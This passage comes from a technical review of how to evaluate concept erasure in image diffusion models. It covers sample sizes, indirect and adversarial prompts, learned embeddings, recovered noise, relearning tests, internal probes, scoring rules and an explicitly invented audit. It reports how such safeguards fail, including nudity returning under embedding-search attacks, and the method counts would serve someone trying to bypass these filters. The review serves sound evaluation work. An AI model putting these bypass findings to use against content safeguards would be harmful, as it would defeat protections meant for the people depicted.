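2. Compare each candidate with the definition of Ω. Remove those that lie inside it, such as *The Starry Night*, and filter the reference images for those that overlap with it. EraseBench lists "weapon" as a neighbour to keep when erasing "gun", but many pictures of weapons show guns.
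3. Mark any concept that the developer trained the model to preserve, and report it separately. Amara and colleagues found that adding similar concepts to this training partly protected them, but also let the erased concept return.
4. Generate images with the original model and drop concepts that it cannot draw reliably. Then measure its success rate again on fresh images. Some concepts pass the first check by luck, and their scores would fall on a second try even if nobody had changed the model.
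5. Record the final list, the prompts and the number of images before generating anything with the unlearned model.

The number of images an evaluator needs depends on the smallest loss worth detecting. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% requires about 200 images from each model for every concept. The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* uses ten images per word, which is enough to measure an average over 100 words or to detect a collapse like the one for "banana", but not to detect a moderate loss on one word.

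A long list will also produce false alarms. If an evaluator tests 100 undamaged concepts at the usual 5% level, about five will appear damaged by chance. Retesting each apparent failure on a fresh batch of images removes most of these. The report should then give the result for every concept, because an average over similar concepts can hide one ruined concept, just as an average over general prompts can.

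## Testing prompts and inputs outside the main evaluation

A concept rate of zero applies only to the inputs that an evaluator tried. If 10,000 ordinary prompts produce no glasses, the bound of 0.03% given earlier holds for prompts of that kind, but a differently worded request may still produce them. Under the strict standard in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026), the probability that the model draws the concept must be at most ε for every possible text prompt. Nobody can test every prompt, and the standard doesn't cover people who supply pictures or retrain the model. Evaluators therefore have to state which inputs their claim of success covers, and the right inputs to cover depend on who will have access to the model.

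| Inputs | Example | Whom they stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | "A photo of a horse" | A customer who asks for the concept by name |
| Indirect descriptions | "A jockey at the racetrack" | A customer who gets the concept without naming it |
| Adversarial prompts | Wording chosen to bring the concept back | Someone determined to get around the block |
| Non-text inputs | A code learned from a photograph, or starting noise derived from one | Users of personalisation and editing tools, and people who misuse them |
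| Further training | A few new pictures of the concept | Anyone who can download the weights |

The number of images a user generates matters, as well as their access. A model that produces the erased concept once in 10,000 images will pass most tests, but someone who generates 10,000 images has a 63% chance of getting the concept at least once.

### Indirect descriptions

Wang and colleagues erased objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then tried prompts that described an object's usual surroundings without naming it. With SEOT, a method that changes the prompt's encoding during generation, horses appeared in 18.5% of images when the prompt named them and 38.5% when it gave only their usual surroundings. The rate rose from 2.5% to 23% with AdvUnlearn and from 0% to 7.5% with STEREO. MACE also erased concepts less reliably when tested with EMMA's long descriptions.

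Like other concept rates, these rates should be compared with the original model's. After ESD erased castles, 6.5% of images for indirect prompts still showed a castle, compared with 9.5% for the original model. For cats, the rate fell from 96% to 38%, so ESD removed a larger share of cats than castles, even though its leak rate for cats was higher.

Methods that block more inputs seem to do more damage to neighbouring concepts. Averaged over five erased objects, STEREO still generated the erased object on 3.5% of indirect prompts but kept only 18% of the original model's success on neighbouring concepts. SEOT kept 85% but generated the erased object on 24.5% of indirect prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overlap inside the network, and the share of success STEREO keeps does fall as their estimate of overlap rises, from 32% for castles to 2% for dogs.

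However, the neighbours listed for "dog" include puppies and labradors, which are dogs, and all seven listed for "snake" are snakes. These belong in the forbidden set, so a model that matched the filtered target would score badly on this measure. The test for "cat" is fairer because most of the neighbours listed are other species, such as tigers and lynxes. On that test, STEREO kept 28%, while AdvUnlearn kept 72% and leaked on none of the direct or indirect prompts. The trade-off still looks real, but less severe than it does from the averages.

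Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound of κ(1 − ε)/L on the damage, which the theorem defines as movement of the internal activations on other concepts' prompts. Here κ is the share of the erased concept's activation region that other concepts also occupy, and L limits how fast the chance of drawing a concept can change as the activations move. Activations can move without changing how often the model draws a donkey, so the theorem doesn't rule out matching the filtered target.

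### Adversarial prompts and inputs other than text

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, tested three methods on wider sets of inputs. They erased each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated 150 images per category from five simple prompts, with 30 random seeds each. They used an object detector, GroundingDINO, to check the images for the erased category. They repeated the test with adversarial prompts and two kinds of non-text input.

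A learned embedding is a code, computed from a reference picture, that acts like a new word in the prompt. Personalisation tools use these embeddings to teach a model what a user's own dog or chair looks like. Editing tools often convert a picture back into the starting noise that would produce it, then generate from that noise. Weng and colleagues prepared both the embeddings and the starting noise with the unlearned model, and also with the original model to simulate people who lack the unlearned weights.

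| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding, from the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, from the unlearned model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Recovered noise, from the original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Recovered noise, from the unlearned model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

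The original model's concept rate was 96.1% on ordinary prompts and 95.0% on adversarial ones. The recovered-noise rows use an empty prompt. Receler's training includes adversarial prompts, which probably explains why such prompts had no effect on it. It only partly resisted learned embeddings and hardly resisted recovered noise. Even with ordinary automobile prompts, half of its images still showed an automobile.

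The noise results are a serious warning for anyone offering an editing tool, but they are weak evidence about what the model retains. Recovered noise already contains much of the picture, so a network never trained on airplanes might rebuild one from it. Learned embeddings raise a similar doubt, since people use them to introduce objects that were not in a model's training data. The benchmark has no retrained model for comparison, so it can't separate what the unlearned model retains from what the input supplies.

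Testing one kind of unusual input doesn't show how a model will respond to others. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven methods on ten objects and three styles. On standard prompts, a classifier found the concept in at most 4.4% of any method's images. With learned embeddings, the rate was 71% for UCE and 6% for STEREO. When the original model ran the first ten of 50 denoising steps and the unlearned model ran the rest, STEREO's rate rose to 21%. The rate for plain gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the concept less likely, stayed at 3%, but a classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 52% of that model's images, compared with 75% of UCE's.

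Lu and colleagues also asked the models to fill in a masked part of a picture of the concept. The classifier found the concept 62–69% of the time for every method, but it judged the whole picture, including the part the model hadn't touched, so those figures are weak evidence of what the models had drawn.

### Further training

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, define behavioural suppression as

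P( sim(x, D_f) ≥ δ ) ≤ ε,

where x is an image from the unlearned model, D_f is the set of examples to forget and sim measures similarity. In words, the model rarely produces anything too close to those examples. They stress that a model can satisfy this while its weights still encode the examples, and they use a relearning test to look for such traces.

The test trains the unlearned model on 20 examples of the erased concept for 50 steps and measures how much the concept rate rises. This rise must be compared with that of a retrained model given the same training, because any competent face generator can quickly learn a new kind of face, even one it has not seen before. Mandal and Gottwald report the unlearned model's rise divided by the retrained model's, so a ratio above 1 suggests that some trace of the concept remained in the unlearned model.

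The paper's experiments erased the digit 1 from one VAE and male faces from another. For the digit, the paper's two methods and two earlier ones had ratios of 0.26 to 0.29, meaning the concept came back more slowly than in the retrained model. For male faces, the same methods had ratios of 1.33 to 1.53, meaning it came back faster. All the models had looked clean or nearly clean when judged by their outputs alone.

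Each ratio comes from one run and 128 generated images per model. The reported figures are consistent with an increase of 111 images for the retrained model and 30 for UNO on digits, and 70 for the retrained model and 95 for UNO on faces. Random variation in image sampling is unlikely to explain either gap, but only repeated runs could show how much the result varies with training.

Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either. Gradient ascent had a ratio of zero on the digit because it had wrecked the model, raising its FID from 21 to 612. An unlearning method might also make the weights hard to train further, even if they still contain the concept. An evaluator should check that the unlearned model can learn an unrelated new concept at a normal speed.

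Mandal and Gottwald also ran membership inference tests and found no increase in privacy risk. For male faces, however, the test was no better than guessing even on the original model, so it had nothing to detect after unlearning.

### Probes inside the network

An evaluator with the weights can also change a model's internal activations while it generates an image. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, do this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They compare the original model's features on matched prompts, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene, and select features whose response to the cat weakened after unlearning. They then add the original model's cat signal to the unlearned model's activations and check whether it generates cats again. As a control, they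 add equally large values to randomly chosen features.

The audit covered six methods and 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 67 of the 78 method-concept pairs had enough suppressed images to test. Detectors found recovery in 40 of the 67, including 26 of 28 pairs involving objects or nudity but only 14 of 39 involving styles or copyrighted characters and logos. A pair counted as a recovery if either of two ways of choosing the layers worked. Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory because they had looked at some test results before settling the design.

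They then kept the probe fixed and tested it on new scenes, using a model from which UCE had erased cats. The detector found cats in 7 of 48 images with the probe, none with random features, and 21 with the original model. The probe's gain over random features, about 15 percentage points, was below the 20-point margin they had required for recovery in the main audit.

Detectors can misclassify a patch of fur as a cat, so three people also rated 80 images from the cat experiment, 20 for each condition. The majority answer was used for each question.

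| Images from | Recognisable cat | Recognisable cat in the requested scene |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Unlearned model | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Unlearned model, random features | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Unlearned model, selected features | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

For this one concept and method, people could recognise the recovered cats, and the difference from the random features is too large to put down to chance.

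The result is less clear evidence about what information remains in the weights, because the added signal comes from the original model and carries information about cats. In a pilot with ESD, the signal put cats into 29 of 40 images for prompts that asked for dogs. The probe shows that the unlearned network can still turn a cat signal into a picture of a cat, but not how much of that signal it could produce by itself. Shi and colleagues leave that question open. Running the same probe on a model trained without cats would help, because a network that can draw fur, whiskers and tigers might also turn the signal into a cat. A negative result is also limited evidence, since another signal or layer might have worked.

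### Suppression and removal

Researchers disagree about whether successful unlearning depends only on a model's outputs or also on the information it retains. Many evaluations measure only outputs, including that of Choi and colleagues, who use PUL and FID. Matching the filtered target and blocking the erased concept are also requirements on outputs, so a model can meet both for a stated set of inputs and still fail a relearning test.

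Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, argue that resisting attacks doesn't establish that a concept is gone. Many methods mainly change the layers that connect text to the picture. The parts of those layers that process the text hold 2.23% of the image network's parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the rest of the network may still be able to draw the concept. To test this, they give the unlearned model a partly noised picture of the concept and no prompt. This test has the same weakness as recovered noise. One of their two scores is also hard to interpret, because they define it as similarity to the original picture but count a higher value as better removal.

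In *Position*, which concerns language models, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for matching a model retrained without a precisely specified set of data. They regard suppression as a legitimate goal that needs another name and other tests. Under their definition, a capability may remain if the retrained model has it too, so a model could meet the definition perfectly and still fail a probe for leftover knowledge.

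Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, treat removal and suppression as separate goals, since a model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might, like the retrained models discussed earlier, still generate something resembling him. Conversely, a person's request to delete their data under European law may have nothing to do with what the model outputs. (Whether that law reaches trained models at all is still under debate.)

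The dispute matters less once the developer has stated a purpose. A company that runs its own image service and wants to keep a cartoon character out of its pictures needs suppression, tested on every kind of input the service accepts, including photographs if customers can upload them for editing. Someone who asks for the removal of their own photographs needs the tests of untraining described earlier rather than a low concept rate.

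If a developer publishes the weights of a model that could produce sexual images of real people, users can train it further, so the suppression needs to survive at least modest retraining. Relearning tests measure this directly, and internal probes can give early warning. For child sexual abuse material that was in the training data, Bogen and colleagues think removal may be necessary in its own right but still not enough.

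### From Stable Diffusion 1.x to newer models

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, and unlearning methods often fit newer models poorly. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) explains that ESD, UCE and Concept Ablation were designed for networks with separate layers that feed the text into the image. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 lack these layers and use an additional text encoder, so researchers have to adapt the methods before they can run them.

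The results depend heavily on how the erasure method is adapted. When Deng and colleagues erased several objects from FLUX 1.0 with eight existing methods, a classifier still recognised the objects in 76–86% of images, compared with 89% for the original model. ESD was the worst, at 86%. But Wang and colleagues, who erased one object at a time, found that ESD worked about as well on FLUX as on older models, although it harmed neighbouring concepts much more.

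| Object erased with ESD | Stable Diffusion 1.4: blocked / neighbours kept | SDXL: blocked / neighbours kept | FLUX: blocked / neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 66% / 87% | 99% / 91% | 83% / 38% |
| Castle | 88% / 83% | 91% / 85% | 85% / 41% |
| Dog | 75% / 94% | 77% / 77% | 78% / 36% |

Some of the neighbouring concepts lost when erasing dogs are themselves dogs, so the model should have lost them. But the cat and castle rows show the same drop on FLUX, where unrelated concepts survived at 95–99%.

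Some methods do carry over from one model to another. After George and colleagues erased Pikachu from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 3, the character appeared in about 1% of images from each, and accuracy on related concepts was 75% and 73%. But *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) reports that older methods do markedly worse on SDXL-Turbo, and suggests that this is partly because the model generates an image in one to four steps instead of dozens.

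Few probes have been run on newer models. In a pilot on FLUX, Shi and colleagues tried to erase a breed of spaniel. The breed appeared in 11 of 48 images with the selected features and 8 of 48 with random ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Benchmarks are behind too, and *eval-unlearn* (2026) lists support for Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL as future work. A developer releasing a newer model can use the older results to decide what to test, but has to run the tests again on that model.

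## Combining the measurements into a verdict

The concept rate, the distance, the set of proportions and the results from wider inputs may conflict. The safest rule for deciding whether to release a model is to set a pass mark for each measurement in advance and require the model to meet all of them. If the limit is a concept rate of 0.5%, a model at 2% fails, however good its other images are.

Pass marks can't rank two models that both pass or both fail, and researchers usually want a ranking. Some therefore compare methods at the same concept rate or plot a trade-off curve, while others calculate a single score.

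### How a single score hides a failure

A common single score is the harmonic mean. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, calculate

H = 2 / ( 1/(1 − e) + 1/s ),

where e is the share of images for the erased concept in which a classifier still recognises it, and s is the share of images for other concepts that it recognises correctly. The harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of its two inputs than an ordinary average does. A model that outputs only static scores 0, because s is 0.

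But the formula gives the two requirements equal weight. A model that removes the concept from 99.9% of images and keeps 90% of everything else scores 0.947, and so does one that removes it from 90% and keeps 99.9%. If the concept is sexual imagery of real people, a developer might accept the first model but could not release the second.

Sun and colleagues' own results include some misleading scores. The table shows four of the methods they tested for erasing 50 celebrities at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

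| Method | Erased celebrities still recognised | Other celebrities recognised | H × 100 | FID on COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 38.9% | 88.3% | 72 | 19.9 |
| RECE | 0% | 36.2% | 53 | 219.0 |
| CA | 1.9% | 32.3% | 49 | 17.0 |
| ESD | 26.2% | 34.5% | 47 | 16.5 |

UCE scores highest of the four even though a detector still recognised the erased celebrities in 39% of its images. RECE beats CA and ESD, but its FID of 219 suggests it has ruined the model's pictures for ordinary captions. The score doesn't reflect this because it doesn't include FID.

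Including FID creates another problem because it has no upper limit and must be converted to a scale from 0 to 1. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) converts it to 1/(1 + ln(1 + FID)), then takes the harmonic mean of that value and the share of attempts that fail to bring the concept back. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an FID of 14.2 in the paper's tests before any erasure, so a model that blocked every attempt and did no damage would score only 0.42. A model that blocked every attempt but had an FID of 40 would score 0.35, as would one that kept the FID of 14.2 but produced the concept in half the attempts.

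The score also depends on how the evaluator tries to bring the concept back. After ESD erased nudity, direct prompts brought it back 4% of the time, and an attack that searches for a suitable embedding did so 86% of the time. The model therefore scores 0.42 on direct prompts and 0.18 under the attack.

*SELECT* (2025) bases its trade-off score partly on the sum of two losses, one on concepts near the erased one and one on unrelated concepts. A 40-point loss on the near concepts alone therefore counts the same as a 20-point loss on each group, although the damage is more concentrated in the first case.

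### Trade-off curves and equal concept rates

Most unlearning methods have a setting that controls how strongly they erase. A trade-off curve shows the concept rate and the damage at several settings. *MidSteer* (2026) presents such curves for language models, and Leonov and colleagues provide the numbers for two in image generation. They erased cars and trucks together from two kinds of CIFAR-10 generator, one based on flow matching and the other on a technique called SiD, and varied the weight their method gives to examples of the erased categories. FID here measures how far the generated images are from the training photographs in the other eight categories.

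| Weight | Flow matching: cars and trucks | Flow matching: FID | SiD: cars and trucks | SiD: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.4% | 5.64 | 2.4% | 3.15 |
| 0.4 | 1.1% | 5.87 | 1.3% | 3.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.95% | 5.81 | 1.9% | 4.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.70% | 8.59 | 1.4% | 6.29 |
| 0.9 | Training failed | – | 21.6% | 10.36 |

With flow matching, raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 removes most of the remaining cars and trucks and barely worsens FID. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 removes few others and worsens FID much more. With SiD, weights of 0.6 and 0.8 are worse than 0.4 on both measures. At 0.9 the erased categories return at about their original rate, so stronger settings don't always erase more.

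At a weight of 0.4, both generators show cars or trucks in a little over 1% of images, and SiD has a much better FID. However, SiD started from a better model. Leonov and colleagues also trained comparable one-step generators from models that were trained without cars or trucks. Those generators had FIDs of 5.12 for flow matching and 2.82 for SiD. The unlearned generators' FIDs are worse by 0.75 and 0.71 respectively, so unlearning harmed image quality about equally in both.

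Leonov and colleagues chose the weight using the same FID and classifier counts that they report. An evaluator should choose the setting first and then measure it again on fresh images. The stopping point also matters, because in long flow-matching runs the erased categories sometimes became more common again after about 20,000 updates.

### UOT-Unlearn and where the removed probability goes

Choi and colleagues designed UOT-Unlearn for generators that turn random noise into a picture in a single step. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible. Here the material is probability, and moving it means changing which picture a given noise input produces.

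Suppose the task is to erase ships, and that some noise gave picture A in the original model and gives picture B in the new one. The cost of the change is

λ · (m − d) if d is less than m, and τ · ‖A − B‖² otherwise,

where d is the distance between B's neural-network features and the average features of 512 ship photographs. The margin m decides what counts as too close to a ship, and λ and τ set the strength of each part. The first part pushes pictures away from ships, and the second discourages the other pictures from changing.

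Ordinary optimal transport would require the new model to match the original distribution exactly, including its ships. Unbalanced optimal transport penalises departures from that distribution instead of forbidding them, so the model can drop ships when the penalty for doing so is smaller than the penalty for generating them.

The second part of the cost also influences what replaces a ship. The cost is lowest when the replacement is a permitted picture with similar pixels, perhaps an airplane against the same sky. It therefore pushes the model towards lookalikes, even though the penalty pushes it towards the proportional sharing of the filtered target.

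To test where the erased probability goes, Choi and colleagues use a generator that produces points in three clusters on a plane. After UOT-Unlearn erased one cluster, that cluster's points moved to the other two. VDU, Panda and colleagues' method, also emptied the cluster but sent points outside all three. This is good evidence that UOT-Unlearn can avoid producing junk. But Choi and colleagues show only a plot, without counts, so it isn't clear whether the two remaining clusters kept their original ratio.

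The same question applies to real pictures. If unlearning turned every ship into an airplane, airplanes would make up 20% of a balanced CIFAR-10 generator's images, compared with 11.1% under the filtered target. PUL would not detect this, and u-FID would not separate it from changes in picture quality. A classifier that sorts images into all ten categories could measure it directly.

The main experiments erased one CIFAR-10 category at a time from two one-step generators, CTM and MeanFlow. Each cell gives PUL and then u-FID.

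| Generator and category | Gradient ascent | Selective Amnesia | SalUn | VDU | UOT-Unlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTM, cars | 88.1% / 160.0 | 91.2% / 49.8 | 90.6% / 41.4 | 53.9% / 72.0 | 80.3% / 9.9 |
| CTM, frogs | 39.2% / 72.2 | 61.9% / 42.5 | 43.2% / 39.0 | 51.3% / 47.1 | 91.0% / 5.1 |
| CTM, ships | 95.4% / 208.8 | 64.5% / 62.5 | 48.7% / 45.7 | 48.4% / 52.1 | 85.2% / 5.9 |
| MeanFlow, cars | 93.4% / 115.6 | 98.1% / 82.9 | 99.4% / 62.8 | 33.7% / 73.7 | 90.6% / 17.7 |
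| MeanFlow, frogs | 60.6% / 47.4 | 58.5% / 21.1 | 50.1% / 20.1 | 50.4% / 66.9 | 96.3% / 19.6 |
| MeanFlow, ships | 85.7% / 49.1 | 85.0% / 20.5 | 78.0% / 15.3 | 71.5% / 33.1 | 90.4% / 21.3 |

For ships on CTM, gradient ascent has the highest PUL but badly degrades the images. UOT-Unlearn keeps the images close to the photographs, but its PUL of 85.2% leaves about 15% of the original ships. If ships made up a tenth of the original model's images, they would still make up about 1.5% after unlearning. Both methods would fail if the limits were 1% for the concept rate and 10 for u-FID.

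That 1.5% includes classifier errors. The classifier is 94% accurate overall, and if its mistakes were spread evenly, it would label about 0.7% of other images as ships. The true rate would then be about 0.9%, just inside the limit, so the verdict depends on how often the classifier mislabels other images as ships, which an evaluator would have to measure.

The u-FID of 5.9 probably understates the damage. The untouched model scores 4.4 on the same test, partly because it generates ships and the reference photographs contain none. Removing the ships perfectly should therefore bring the score below 4.4.

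UOT-Unlearn has the highest PUL in only three of the six rows, although Choi and colleagues say it achieves the highest consistently. Its u-FID is the lowest in five, so its main advantage is in preservation. The other methods were also at a disadvantage because they were designed for multi-step models and Choi and colleagues had to adapt them. The adapted versions of Selective Amnesia and SalUn train the generator to turn ships into random noise, which raises u-FID by design.

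Leonov and colleagues report 0.54% ships and an FID of 3.22 for their SiD generator. Both figures are better than UOT-Unlearn's on CTM, so ranking the two results doesn't require a scoring rule. The two generators were trained differently, though, so the gap doesn't come only from the unlearning methods.

### TILDE's comparison of eleven methods

George and colleagues compare TILDE, which trains the model towards the soft target described earlier, with ten other methods and variants on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table below gives the methods' averages for artistic styles. "Removed" is unlearning accuracy, and the next two columns show how often the model still drew related styles and unrelated subjects correctly.

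| Method | Removed | Related | Unrelated | FADE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 254 | 10.0 |
| ESD-x | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 200 | 9.5 |
| UCE | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 138 | 14.8 |
| CA | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 152 | 7.3 |
| MACE | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 67,370 | 181.1 |
| DUO | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 358 | 9.0 |
| EraseFlow | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 400 | 17.6 |
| Meta | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 40,435 | 21.9 |
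| Scissorhands (SHS) | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 150 | 171.3 |
| EraseDiff (EDiff) | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 287 | 6.8 |
| TILDE | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 130 | 9.6 |

Ranking the methods by any single column would be a mistake. EDiff has the best FID but removes the style from only 32% of images, and UCE has the second-best FADE but removes it from only 29%. MACE removes the style every time but generates almost nothing else correctly. A harmonic mean of the first two columns gives ESD-u and EraseFlow about 0.65 each, although ESD-u leaves the style in 45% of images and EraseFlow loses about half of the related images.

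Only CA and TILDE pass if the thresholds are 0.85 for removal and 0.70 for related styles. Their removal scores are nearly equal, but TILDE does better on related styles and FADE, while CA does better on unrelated subjects and FID.

TILDE's lead in the averages also depends on one style, Monet. Without it, CA would lead on both removing the target style and keeping related ones. For Monet, TILDE removed the style from 87% of images and scored 0.74 for keeping related styles, compared with CA's 66% and 0.56. For Van Gogh, both removed the style from 95% of images, but CA kept more of the related styles (0.81, compared with 0.75). For cartoon style, CA removed it from 97% of images and TILDE from 82%, and they kept related styles almost equally well.

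For objects, the choice is between TILDE and DUO. TILDE removes more (0.97 versus 0.91), but DUO keeps more related concepts (0.76 versus 0.72). A strict limit on the concept rate favours TILDE, and a looser one favours DUO.

One row in the character results shows why failed runs need reporting. After ESD-x erased Pikachu, the model scored 1.00 for removal, 0 for everything else and 0.0 on CLIP similarity. Even MACE's worst runs had CLIP scores above 16, so ESD-x's images were probably blank or missing. The run still counts as perfect erasure in ESD-x's average, and it lowers the average for related characters from 0.30 to 0.23.

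TILDE's FADE scores need particularly careful interpretation. George and colleagues describe the ideal reference as a model trained from scratch without the concept, but they compute FADE against Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas with one style left out. Like the retrained models in Cho and colleagues' experiment, this model had probably learned something about Van Gogh from the web.

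The FADE and removal columns also average different styles: both include Van Gogh and Monet, but the third is Picasso for FADE and cartoon style for removal. There is no FADE score for the unchanged model. In Cho and colleagues' tests, the unchanged model scored better than all four unlearning methods, so TILDE's 130 could be the best of the eleven scores and still be worse than the unchanged model's.

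George and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and other papers report better results for MACE than they do. In their test, accuracy on unrelated subjects was zero after MACE erased Van Gogh. Sun and colleagues report a COCO FID of 12.3 after the same erasure, slightly better than ESD's 13.6. In Wei and colleagues' benchmark, MACE lowered the model's score on similar styles by only about 11 points.

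Those two papers used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is very similar to 1.5. George and colleagues' own MACE run for Pikachu also worked normally, scoring 0.85 on unrelated subjects. So a fault or an unsuitable setting in the style runs seems more likely than a general weakness in MACE.

### A complete audit of the glasses example

The results in this audit are invented. A company wants to offer a service that generates random faces without glasses, and may later add a tool for editing customers' photographs. It will not release the model's weights. The evaluator tests four candidates: the original model, a model that outputs static, a leaky model and a good one.

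The evaluator records these pass marks before generating any test images:

1. The 95% upper bound on the concept rate must be at most 0.5%.
2. The FID between the model's permitted images and the filtered target must be at most 1 above the noise floor.
3. The share of men and the share of people over 60 must each be within three percentage points of the target, and so must the whole 95% interval for each difference. Age is included because Moon and colleagues found that removing glasses can make people look younger.
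4. For the editing tool only, glasses may appear in at most 5% of images made from photographs of people who wear them.

The detector catches 90% of faces with glasses and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. To build the reference, the evaluator generates about 22,400 faces from the original model and discards those that the detector flags. People then remove by hand the 220 or so faces with glasses that the detector missed. This leaves 20,000 reference faces, of which 47.8% are men and 14.0% are people over 60. Splitting them repeatedly into random halves gives a noise floor of 2.0, so the limit on FID is 3.0.

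Each candidate then generates 10,000 faces. People check every face the detector flags and 3,000 chosen at random from the rest. Before measuring FID and the two shares, the evaluator replaces any face that has glasses with a new one that doesn't.

| Invented result | Unchanged | Static | Leaky | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 990 | 0 | 189 | 109 |
| Corrected concept rate | 10.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
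| Upper bound (limit 0.5%) | 10.5%, fail | 0.1%, pass | 1.2%, fail | 0.3%, pass |
| FID (limit 3.0) | 2.0, pass | 430, fail | 2.1, pass | 2.6, pass |
| Men (target 47.8%) | 47.7%, pass | No faces, fail | 47.9%, pass | 47.0%, pass |
| Over 60 (target 14.0%) | 14.1%, pass | No faces, fail | 13.8%, pass | 12.9%, pass |
| Glasses when editing photographs (limit 5%) | 94%, fail | 0%, pass | 71%, fail | 38%, fail |

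For the good model, the observed rate of 1.09% gives a corrected rate of (1.09 − 1)/89, or about 0.1%. This is consistent with the hand checks, in which nine of the 109 flagged faces actually had glasses and none of the 3,000 others did. Allowing for chance in both checks gives the upper bound of 0.3%.

The unchanged model passes every test of its permitted images, because the filtered target consists of those same images. The static model passes both tests for glasses and fails all the others. The leaky model is the easiest to approve by mistake, because it has a PUL of 90%, an unlearning accuracy of 99% and a better FID than the good model. But it puts glasses on one face in a hundred, which is twice the limit.

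The good model probably generates fewer older people. The gap is 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 2.1. This loss is within the limit, but the report should still mention it.

The evaluator concludes that the good model meets both requirements, within the stated limits, for faces generated from random codes. The model is not suitable for the editing tool, even if some of the glasses in that test came from the uploaded photographs. The evaluator did not test further training, so the verdict doesn't cover releasing the weights.

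### What a report must disclose

- **Definition:** what counts as the concept, including borderline cases, and what the model should draw when a prompt names it.
- **Pass marks:** the limits, who set them, and whether they did so before seeing any results.
- **Reference:** how the evaluator made and checked it. For a retrained model, the report should state which model it started from and what data it left out.
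- **Detector:** its catch rate and false-alarm rate on the unlearned model's images, and whether the unlearning method also used it.
- **Concept rate:** the rates before and after unlearning, the upper bound, and the numbers of prompts and images, for each concept as well as on average.
- **Distance:** the score, the sample size, the noise floor and the unchanged model's score.
- **Preservation:** separate results for related concepts and for general prompts.
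- **Training:** the strength setting and stopping point, how the developer chose them, how many runs there were and which ones failed.
- **Rival methods:** who ran them, what they changed, and whether the results agree with other papers.
- **Scope:** which inputs the evaluator tried, which users they represent and which uses remain untested.
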